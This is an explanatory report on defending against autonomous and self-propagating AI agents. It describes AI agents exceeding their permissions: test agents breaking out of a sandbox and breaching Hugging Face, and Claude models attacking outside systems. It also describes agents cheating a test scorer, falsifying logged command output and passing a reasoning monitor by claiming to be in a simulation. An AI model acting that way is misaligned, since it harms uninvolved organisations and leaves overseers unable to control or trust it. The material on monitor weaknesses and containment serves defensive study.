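Abandoned devices are harder to fix because once a manufacturer stops issuing patches, the owner can only replace the device or cut off its connections. The problem is urgent for routers and remote-access equipment at the edge of a company's network, because they are exposed to the internet and, as Kutscher points out, usually cannot run endpoint detection software. Even where patches existed, organisations completely fixed only about 54% of edge-device flaws over a year, according to Verizon's 2025 report as covered by SecurityWeek.

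### Could defenders run out of serious flaws?

Anthropic expects defenders to win in the end. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and its developers can search for them before release, when attackers cannot. If developers always have models at least as good as the attackers', they should find most serious flaws first.

Attack records provide some support for this. Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all new flaws. Newly published flaws also rose by 45% in six months, while newly exploited ones rose by 10%. It is too early to conclude much, however, because nearly a third of first attacks come more than a year after the flaw is published.

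New code keeps adding flaws. If each month developers add n flaws and find and fix a fraction f of the existing ones, the total settles at n/f, where additions balance repairs. With 20 new flaws a month and 10% of existing flaws fixed, the total settles at 200. Doubling the repair rate lowers it to 100, but if AI also helps developers write twice as much code of the same quality, it returns to 200. Defenders can therefore exhaust the flaws only if they stop most new ones before release, so checking new code is at least as important as searching old code.

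Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox were over ten times as many as it had made two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. They made the browser safer, but they also showed that the older model's results were far from complete. If a much stronger model searched the same code and found almost nothing new, that would be better evidence that the flaws are running out.

Even a version of Firefox with no security flaws would protect only the people who installed it. Browsers update automatically, so most users would have it within days or weeks. Industrial controllers, hospital equipment and office printers may run the same software for ten years or more, and an agent could exploit its flaws long after the developers had fixed them all in the current version.

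## How have real defences fared against autonomous agents?

In 2025 and 2026 autonomous agents got into the systems of several real organisations, and defenders often took days or months to notice. The best-documented cases are the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and four break-ins by Anthropic's models. None of these involved self-propagation, because no model launched a copy of itself on a victim's machine. But they are the clearest evidence so far of how quickly defenders notice an agent on a real network and how they respond.

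### Warnings at OpenAI

The agents that entered Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test on a network without direct internet access, and without the safeguards of its public models, to measure the agents' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they shared a server that supplied software packages, and agents in OpenAI's research network had been leaving messages for one another on it since May.

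According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found agents using the server to exchange messages, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

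Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. An investigation uncovered the takeover only after this failure. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and built a replacement server. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

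The alarm on 27 June came within 28 hours of the takeover, inside the 1.4 days that a defender would have had in the logistic model of the Toronto outbreak. Detection was therefore fast enough, and the failure was in the decision about how to respond. Pausing a test does little harm if the alarm is false, so this is a good case for an automatic response. The repair in early July failed because it closed only one path, and the agents were persistent enough to find another within a day of resuming work.

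### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

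Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the answers but believed that a scorer would check how they got them, although OpenAI had no such check.

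An agent first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from that server to administrator-level access in several *clusters*, groups of machines that a company manages together. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They used stolen credentials to get past the network controls that protected some of Hugging Face's data.

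The agents installed a small program on the captured servers to collect orders and send back results. This was close to the design Michael Bailey expects of a real AI botnet, because the models stayed on OpenAI's computers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the break-in. This is real-world evidence for using language models to sort alerts, but the alerts did not stop the agents from spreading widely over the weekend. Hugging Face later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

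Hugging Face then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that also directed Anthropic's experiment with emulated Android devices. Running the model on its own machines, the company finished in hours a job that it says would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

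### What ended the attack

Hugging Face closed the way in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was 46 hours after the first command.

Most of the attacking agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. A large share of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it. Nobody can therefore tell how well Hugging Face would have coped if all 700 agents had kept going.

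The agents were also fairly careful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attack aimed at deleting data or locking machines could have done far more damage in 46 hours with the same access.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on its research network. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered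 its role.

Staff responded much faster to the alarm on 19 July than to the one in June. They began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of a machine beneath the package server. A defender who needs several hours to respond may therefore lose some of the tools the response depends on.

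Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They regained administrator control using secret key material that earlier agents had left on the package server. That material was still there after the earlier agents were stopped. A self-propagating agent could benefit in the same way if a defender cleaned the hosts it had infected but overlooked a shared folder of stolen passwords.

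OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, blocked ExploitGym and rebuilt the compromised systems. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using this family of research models had been shut down, but OpenAI then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Even a company that owns all the computers involved can have trouble finding every running copy of a model.

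### Would better monitoring have stopped it?

Before acting, these models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. OpenAI already used another model to check the reasoning of some internal agents for signs of misbehaviour, but had focused on agents that write code for its staff, not on research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

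That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans very openly. One wrote "We've found other agents!" when it came across the messages. But OpenAI developed the current system after studying this incident, so the system should do well on it. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim, because the scope OpenAI agreed with Wijk and colleagues didn't include the effectiveness of safeguards.

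An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody did. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. A response would therefore take about an hour if the rules work as intended.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would also have helped. In its own preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its former level when they ran with the instructions and software of its public coding product. OpenAI also found in its own experiments that a second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

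The reliability of the records is less clear. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), mostly as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, though it may be referring to different records. The agents were trying to deceive the test's scorer, not a defender, but the falsified output supports the Toronto team's decision not to rely on logs that an agent could change.

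In their independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had turned up three incidents. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as serious.

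In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test had left the connection open. Each run used a single Claude model, with no coordination, and lasted 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it reached | What is known of how it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's database | No reported intervention during the run |
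| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target; it copied user data and deleted records | No reported intervention during the runs |
| Internal research model | Accounts at unrelated organisations | It stopped when it realised that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside organisations | It had tried to abandon the task but could not |

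Mythos 5's package comes closest to self-propagation because the code reached 15 machines whose owners had no connection with the test, though it carried no copy of the model. The research model's decision to stop was encouraging, but Anthropic doubts that the model would reliably do so. When the company reran the episode from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

Anthropic also tested which of its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that watch a model as it works and can block its actions caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The filters for dangerous requests on one of its public models would have stopped all three. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards caught two but missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated the claim as true.

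This is a serious weakness in the kind of monitoring that OpenAI is now expanding. An agent that reveals its reasoning can still get past such a monitor if the reasoning contains a convincing excuse. Limits on network traffic are safer in this respect because they do not depend on what the agent believes or writes. Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

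### Spies, a code maintainer and a health portal

Criminals and spies also use agents deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did most of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days investigating it, closing the accounts and warning victims. Closing the accounts could end the campaign only because the attackers were not using a downloaded model.

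AISI has reported unauthorised behaviour in its own tests, including a case in which a human maintainer rejected malicious code. Code review is slow, but it let the maintainer stop the code before it reached other users. An incident at an Australian Medicare portal took longer to detect. The access took place in June 2026, was discovered in August and became public in September.

### Delays compared with the time available

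The next table gives the delays in the cases with usable dates. Some delays end when people noticed the agent and others when they acted.

| Case (2026) | Delay runs from | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Takeover, 26 June | Discovery of the takeover, 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's tests | Renewed internet access, 8 July | First steps to stop the tests, 19 July | 11.7 days |
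| OpenAI's research network | Alarm, 19 July | First steps to stop the tests, 19 July | 5.6 hours |
| Hugging Face | First command on a server, 11 July | Last recorded action, 13 July | 46 hours |
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 | Break-in, January | Discovery, August | About 7 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | Access, June | Discovery, August | About 2 months |

The two longer delays at OpenAI are close to Mandiant's ten-day median, so in those cases OpenAI was no faster than an ordinary organisation, even though it is a leading AI company and had direct access to the agents' records.

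At the Toronto agent's fitted rate of 0.69 infections a day, an average removal time of nine days would give a reproduction number of about 6. Hugging Face's 46 hours would give about 1.3, so an outbreak would still grow. The Toronto trials' early growth implied a shorter limit on removal time, about 16 hours, and Hugging Face took nearly three times that long. Only OpenAI's response on 19 July was fast enough, and its time excludes the period before the alarm.

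These are single cases, but the model requires an average over many hosts. The two longest delays are also weak evidence about removal. Anthropic's runs ended by themselves within 34 hours, whereas a self-propagating agent would have continued after the test ended. The months that followed were therefore a delay in learning about a past break-in.

The Hugging Face agents also moved faster inside the network than the Toronto agent did. To stop them from gaining administrator-level access across several clusters, Hugging Face would have had to isolate the first server within 13 hours, on a Saturday night. Its new alert system could make that possible if the person it wakes has the authority to cut off a server immediately.

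### Carelessness or a warning?

Security specialists have tended to treat the Hugging Face case as a familiar kind of failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker used familiar techniques, though with new speed and autonomy. It also argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, namely that any machine running untrusted code should be isolated and that credentials should be short-lived and limited in what they allow.

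Others see the case mainly as a warning about the agents. One of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it is a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. OpenAI accepts that its controls were too weak, but also argues that defenders should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction.

Carelessness explains much of what happened at OpenAI. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and investigated the messages, the July attack would probably not have happened. But carelessness doesn't explain why the agents found a new way out within a day of the repair, or why more than 90% of those already using the messages joined an attack that no person had ordered. These facts matter more to owners of ordinary networks, who can't improve another laboratory's isolation and have to deal with whatever escapes.

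Coordination also made the agents easier to find. They sent most of their messages through one server, which broke down under the volume in early July. OpenAI later disrupted the exchange by disabling 311 storage areas on the replacement server. The Toronto agent's copies also needed some way to communicate. A defender who finds that channel can cut it and use its records to identify infected hosts that have not yet set off an alarm.

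## Who could stop an outbreak on machines that no single defender controls?

No one could stop such an outbreak alone. OpenAI could shut down its own agents, and Hugging Face could rebuild its own servers, but an agent that spread to home routers, cameras and television boxes would be on machines belonging to millions of owners, most of whom would never look for it. Internet providers and cloud companies could probably slow it most, because each can disconnect many machines without waiting for their owners to act.

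A small share of neglected machines can keep an outbreak growing even if every other machine is well defended. Suppose every infected host spreads the agent at the Toronto rate of 0.69 infections a day. Owners isolate 90% of infected hosts after one day, but the other 10% stay infected for 60 days. The average removal time is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60, or 6.9 days, and the reproduction number is about 4.8. The neglected share would have to fall below about 0.8% to bring the reproduction number below 1. A neglected television box would spread the agent more slowly than this calculation assumes, because it has to query a model elsewhere, but it might stay infected for far longer than 60 days.

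### Mirai and Kimwolf

In August 2016 a worm called Mirai began spreading among cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimates that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. That October somebody used a Mirai botnet to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people in the United States and Europe could not reach Twitter or Netflix.

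Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it, but the worm could return within minutes if the owner had not changed the password. Its three creators pleaded guilty in 2017. By then one of them had published the code and other criminals were running botnets built from it, so prosecuting the three could not end the problem.

Kimwolf grew larger, reaching 1.8 million infected devices in December 2025 by the security company XLab's count. The devices were spread over more than 220 countries, according to CyberInsider. In January KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that another company, Synthient, had counted more than two million, two-thirds of them Android television boxes with no security built in. Kimwolf's operators used the devices to relay other people's traffic and to flood websites. They issued an estimated 1.7 billion attack commands in three days in November,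 according to The Hacker News (2025).

Most of the boxes accepted maintenance connections without a password. Home routers normally block such connections from outside, but Kimwolf got around the routers through *residential proxy networks*, which rent out the internet connections of ordinary homes. SecurityWeek traces many infections to addresses offered by IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks. Many boxes come with proxy software already installed. Security Boulevard's *What’s On the Tube Or Rather in the Tube* cites Synthient's researchers, who wrote that Kimwolf would find and exploit such a box within minutes of its connection to a home network.

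Neither botnet needed AI to spread. Anthropic's experiment with 15 of these boxes showed that a self-propagating agent would gain little computing power from them. The agent could still use them to relay its traffic and to store stolen passwords until it found better machines.

### Seizing domains and servers

Devices in a botnet usually take orders from a control server, which they find through a domain name. A court can order a registrar to hand over the name, or a hosting company can disconnect the server. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research team at network company Lumen, worked with partners to disrupt more than 550 control servers of Kimwolf and the related Aisuru botnet from early October 2025. Kimwolf still grew quickly over the following months. TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million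 devices* reports that its operators also began to use the Ethereum Name Service. This service keeps its records on a blockchain, so no registrar can cancel a name there on a court's order.

An agent whose copies communicate directly has no central server to seize. GameOver Zeus, a criminal botnet of at least half a million computers, also passed orders directly from one infected machine to the next. In 2014 police and security companies disrupted it by feeding its machines false lists of neighbours, so that they contacted computers the defenders controlled. That method works as long as every infected machine follows the same fixed rules for finding others. An agent might notice that its neighbours had stopped being useful and look for new ones.

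Losing communication would also disrupt an agent less than an ordinary botnet, whose devices usually stop attacking when they receive no orders. A copy of the agent with access to a model could keep choosing targets by itself. Cutting the connections between copies would still slow the outbreak, though not end it, because the copies could no longer share passwords or divide up the work.

### Cleaning machines by court order

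Emotet was a botnet that criminals rented out to install other malicious software. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers, and German police used the servers to send infected machines a program that removed Emotet on 25 April. Criminals rebuilt the botnet that November, using another botnet that was still running.

Machines infected with PlugX, a spying tool, kept contacting one of its control servers after its operators had abandoned the server. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired the server's internet address for $7 and saw 90,000 to 100,000 addresses contact it every day. This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. By January 2025 the FBI, working with French authorities and with warrants from a US court, had used that command to remove PlugX from about 4,250 American computers and networks.

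Both operations relied on infected machines accepting orders from whoever controlled the server. The designer of a self-propagating agent could make it accept no such orders, or make every copy obey only orders signed with a secret key. The warrants also covered only machines in the United States, so Sekoia had to offer the same method to other governments one by one.

Investigators can sometimes get into infected machines without a control server. In 2021 a court allowed the FBI to delete back doors that intruders had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange mail servers, and the FBI used those same back doors to enter. It did not patch the servers, so their owners still had to fix the original flaw. The method was practical because the back doors were similar across many servers. If an agent entered each machine differently, investigators would have to find a way into each one, and a judge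 would have to approve break-ins whose methods nobody could describe in advance.

### Worms that repair the machines they enter

A more drastic idea is to release a *counter-worm*, which spreads as an attacker's worm does but removes the intruder and fixes the weakness. Somebody tried this in August 2003, when a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Within a week, another worm, Welchia, was using the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It was also programmed to remove itself in 2004.

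Welchia patched some machines, but it searched for new ones so aggressively that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Owners had no chance to test the patch or choose when to restart, and an untested patch or unplanned restart could be dangerous on a machine that monitors a patient or controls a factory.

A late start also puts a counter-worm at a disadvantage. Suppose it spreads as fast as the agent, and neither can take a machine from the other. If the agent holds 100 machines when the counter-worm starts on one, the ratio stays at about 100 to 1 as both grow, so the counter-worm ends up protecting only about 1% of the machines.

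A fixed-code counter-worm could spread much faster than an agent like Toronto's. At Code Red's early rate of 1.8 infections an hour, one copy would become 100,000 in about six and a half hours, while the number of copies of the agent would grow by about a fifth. But the counter-worm could enter and repair machines only through flaws its author knew about. The agent could use a different flaw, or patch the known one after entering to keep other programs out. A counter-worm that adapted as well as the agent would itself be a self-propagating agent, and it would be just as hard to predict what it would do and to find every copy afterwards.

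Entering a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the intruder means to repair it. A court could authorise a counter-worm on machines within its jurisdiction, but the program would have difficulty determining where each machine is, and a mistake could look like an attack on another country. These objections seem decisive against a worm that chooses its own targets, but they are weaker against a repair that a court approves for a known list of machines and that investigators have tested on the same model of device.

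### Filtering and quarantine by internet providers

Internet providers have a legal relationship with their customers and can act on traffic without entering anyone's machine. In November 2016 an attempt to infect customers' routers at the German provider Deutsche Telekom with a variant of Mirai knocked about 900,000 routers offline. The company filtered the attack traffic and sent the routers new software. It could do both because it supplied many of the routers as well as the connection.

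A provider can also *quarantine* a customer by blocking nearly all traffic and showing a page that explains how to remove the infection. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this with 220 customers of a Dutch provider who had Mirai on their networks. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had removed the infection. Sending only an email made no observable difference. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared even when customers received no warning, probably in part because restarting a device removes Mirai. Quarantine may therefore help relatively more against an agent that survives a restart.

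Blocking an infected device matters more for containment than cleaning it, because a quarantined device cannot infect anyone outside the home even if its owner ignores the warning page for a month. Quarantine would work just as well on an agent with no central server, if the internet provider could recognise the infection. Mirai's scanning of the internet was easy to notice, but an agent might contact few addresses and use ordinary encrypted connections. Providers could look for television boxes that exchange traffic with unfamiliar servers all day, though boxes in a proxy network show the same pattern. Providers would have little need to tell the two apart if they aimed to quarantine every kind of infected box.

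The devices in a home usually share one internet address, so quarantining it may disconnect a work laptop or an emergency telephone because one television box is infected. The agent could also keep spreading inside the home, where the provider can't see the traffic. Many providers would have to take part. In the simulations of Code Red described earlier, filtering at the 40 best-connected providers limited a worm much better than filtering at three-quarters of customer networks, so an agreement among a few dozen large providers could achieve a great deal without a global internet shutdown.

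Governments can require this cooperation. In December 2024 Germany's cybersecurity agency ordered providers with more than 100,000 customers to redirect traffic from about 30,000 devices infected with Badbox, malware found mainly on cheap Android devices. This cut the devices off from their control servers. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the FBI reported a successor, Badbox 2.0, after the original campaign was disrupted. Criminals had infected some devices before purchase and others during set-up, so sales of new devices kept adding infections.

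### Recalls and forced updates

A manufacturer that can update its devices automatically could fix a weakness on millions of them in a day. It would need to know about the weakness, still be in business, and have a secure way to send the update. An intruder who took over that update system could reach every device just as quickly.

Manufacturers of the cheapest devices often do not meet these conditions. After the attack on Dyn, the Chinese company Xiongmai announced a recall of some of its cameras in the United States, but other companies had sold cameras containing its parts under their own brands, which made the owners hard to trace. The unbranded boxes that Kimwolf infected are a worse problem, because defenders can hardly rely on a supplier to clean a device that it shipped with proxy software installed.

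Rules on new products help gradually. Since April 2024, British law has banned the sale of connected consumer devices with a universal default password, which would block Mirai's original method. The ban doesn't affect devices already in people's homes, and replacing those may take ten years. Online shops could stop selling the worst boxes much sooner, but this too would only keep the number in use from growing.

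### Cloud companies and model developers

An agent that needs large processors depends on machines that are easier to find than television boxes. Many of these machines are in data centres run by a few cloud companies, which can disconnect a rented machine from the network without the customer's cooperation and without trusting any software on it.

Suppose 1,000 captured processors answer queries for every copy of an agent, and cloud companies disconnect 900 of them. Each remaining processor must serve ten times as many copies. If access to the model limits the agent's speed, as it may have in Toronto, its infection rate falls from 0.69 a day to 0.069, and defenders have about 14 days to remove each host instead of 1.4. The agent could avoid much of this slowdown by using smaller models or finding processors in universities and private companies. Cloud companies also need a reliable way to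 tell an agent's queries from a customer's own AI work, since cutting off the wrong customer could stop a hospital's or bank's systems.

If the agent queries a commercial model through a stolen account, the model's developer can close the account and look for similar queries from other accounts. An agent with hundreds of stolen keys could keep switching accounts, so the developer would have to recognise its behaviour, not just block one account at a time.

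None of this works on an open-weight model running on a seized machine, because no query passes through the developer's computers. A developer could require permission each time the model starts, but anyone with the file could run it in software that skips the check. Download sites could remove the model, but infected machines could still copy the file from one another. Internet and cloud providers might notice some of those transfers.

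### What governments have asked for

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. US agencies now say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because of an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The table summarises the ten practices, drawing on National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

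| Stage | Practices | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents only the access they need, allow traffic only to approved addresses, build ways to shut agents down quickly, and rehearse |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor the model, its software, the host and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence, shut down affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and cancel credentials they accessed |
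| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Tell affected parties, notify the government, and share lessons publicly where appropriate |

Several practices address failures in the July attack on Hugging Face. For example, OpenAI resumed testing after closing one path, and agents soon found another. Under practice 7, the developer would test its containment before restarting. Practice 1 also calls for particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without supervision. An agent needs one of those routes to spread without relying on its developer's computers.

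The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", in CISA's words, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The lawyers writing in National Law Review still expect courts to use the practices as a standard of reasonable conduct, which could give them some legal force. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours.

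The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. This definition fits an agent that escapes from a laboratory but excludes one that a criminal releases, even if both do the same thing on a stranger's machine.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, complains that the NIST document offers the owners of those machines little beyond a recommendation that developers notify them. He writes that between July and October four leading laboratories disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents, roughly half of which reached an outside party. OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. His company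 may gain business from greater attention to victims, but his complaint is sound, because an owner who learns of an intrusion after 84 days is far too late to help contain an outbreak that doubles daily.

CISA, the NSA and four agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had earlier issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance for organisations that build or use AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies advise these organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, give each agent its own identity and narrow permissions, and require human approval before actions with serious consequences. They also recommend dividing the network to contain failures. The NSA encourages organisations to adopt these measures, but they are voluntary.

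The May guidance's passage on "rogue agents" concerns a compromised agent that misleads others in the same organisation's system, which is closer to a prompt worm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say such an agent could pass malicious plans from peer to peer. A company that followed their advice would leave a self-propagating agent fewer powerful accounts to steal once it got in, but the advice would not protect a television box whose owner has never heard of it.

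Neither document makes anyone responsible for isolating infected machines that belong to the public, or for deciding when internet providers should act together. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating a single host may not stop an agent with access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guidance and may add a section on misuse and malfunction. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, had already argued for comprehensive emergency plans for AI systems that escape human oversight.

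### The Conficker Working Group

Companies and researchers have filled such a gap before without waiting for a government to assign the job. In November 2008, a worm called Conficker began spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. It infected millions of computers, which each day generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author could regain control of the computers by registering any one of those names.

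Researchers worked out how the worm produced the names and could predict each day's list. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies and organisations that manage domain names announced a joint effort, later known as the Conficker Working Group, to register or block the names first. The worm's author responded with a version that produced 50,000 names a day under more than 100 domain endings, many of them run by different countries. Within weeks, the group persuaded most of those countries' registries to cooperate.

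The group needed near-complete cooperation. Each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000 names, so if the author obtained just one name a day, about 1% of machines would find it that day and about 26% would find one within a month. The group prevented most of this, but in April the author sent an update through direct connections between infected machines, which blocking domains could not stop. The US Department of Homeland Security later paid for a review, which credited the group with keeping Conficker's author from taking full control and called the group's inability to clean the infected computers its biggest failure.

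A similar group for a self-propagating agent would need different members. Cloud companies could disconnect processors and internet providers could quarantine home connections, but domain registries could do little if the agent's copies never looked up a control server. The members would need to agree beforehand on what evidence justifies a disconnection and who pays for a mistaken one. Conficker's opponents took nearly three months to announce their group, but an outbreak that doubled every day would grow from 1,000 machines to about a million in ten days.

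## What would hold against a much more capable AI?

Defences that make an action impossible, such as unplugging a cable so that no traffic can pass through it, would hold best against a much more capable AI. Defences that depend on recognising an attack would weaken most, because a better agent could find unknown flaws, imitate ordinary traffic and deceive the people who run a network. Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more as AI improves, and the answer probably differs between a large bank and a small school.

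### Limits that intelligence doesn't remove

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers AI at several levels, up to systems far better than any human expert. Some limits remain even for those systems. A random 16-character password drawn from the 94 characters on a keyboard has about 3.7 × 10^31 possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, finding it would take about 590 billion years on average, and a more intelligent attacker would have to make just as many guesses.

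Bandwidth is another hard limit. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment would take 11 days to transfer over a one-megabit-per-second connection, however capable the agent sending it.

Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. In the 2010s DARPA tried this on an unmanned helicopter, with software built around seL4, an operating-system core that researchers had proved correct. Professional attackers started with control of one part of the onboard computer and could not reach the flight controls.

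Such proofs rest on assumptions, for example that the hardware works as designed. Lohn thinks a very intelligent AI would be more likely to find a way around an assumption than to break the limit itself. The AI might get the 16-character password by persuading the owner to type it into a fake login page. Most of today's encryption has no proof of security. Experts believe it is hard to break, but a sufficiently intelligent AI might prove them wrong.

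### Six defences against a stronger attacker

Detecting known behaviour is the most fragile defence, because its rules describe what earlier intruders did and an agent that knows the rules can do something else. Hiding still slows the agent down. Suppose a server makes about 1,000 outside connections a day, give or take 32, and an agent adds ten. The extra connections wouldn't stand out on any single day, but they grow in proportion to time, while the random variation in the total grows only with the square root of time. After 90 days, the total is above normal by about three times its usual variation. Real traffic also changes for innocent reasons, so a defender would probably need longer to detect the agent.

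Trained defenders already do badly against attackers they did not face in training, and a more capable attacker would be better at misleading them. Lohn points out that an attacker could test a deceptive input billions of times on a similar model before using it. Models have also tended to become easier to manipulate as they grew more capable, because more complex inputs leave more room to hide an attack. The defender's main advantage is hardware, since the network's owner can run the largest model they can afford on its machines, while an intruder has to use a small model or risk exposure by sending data to a large one.

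A patch closes its flaw to every attacker, but a more capable attacker knows about more unpatched flaws. How well patching works therefore depends on how many flaws remain and who finds them first.

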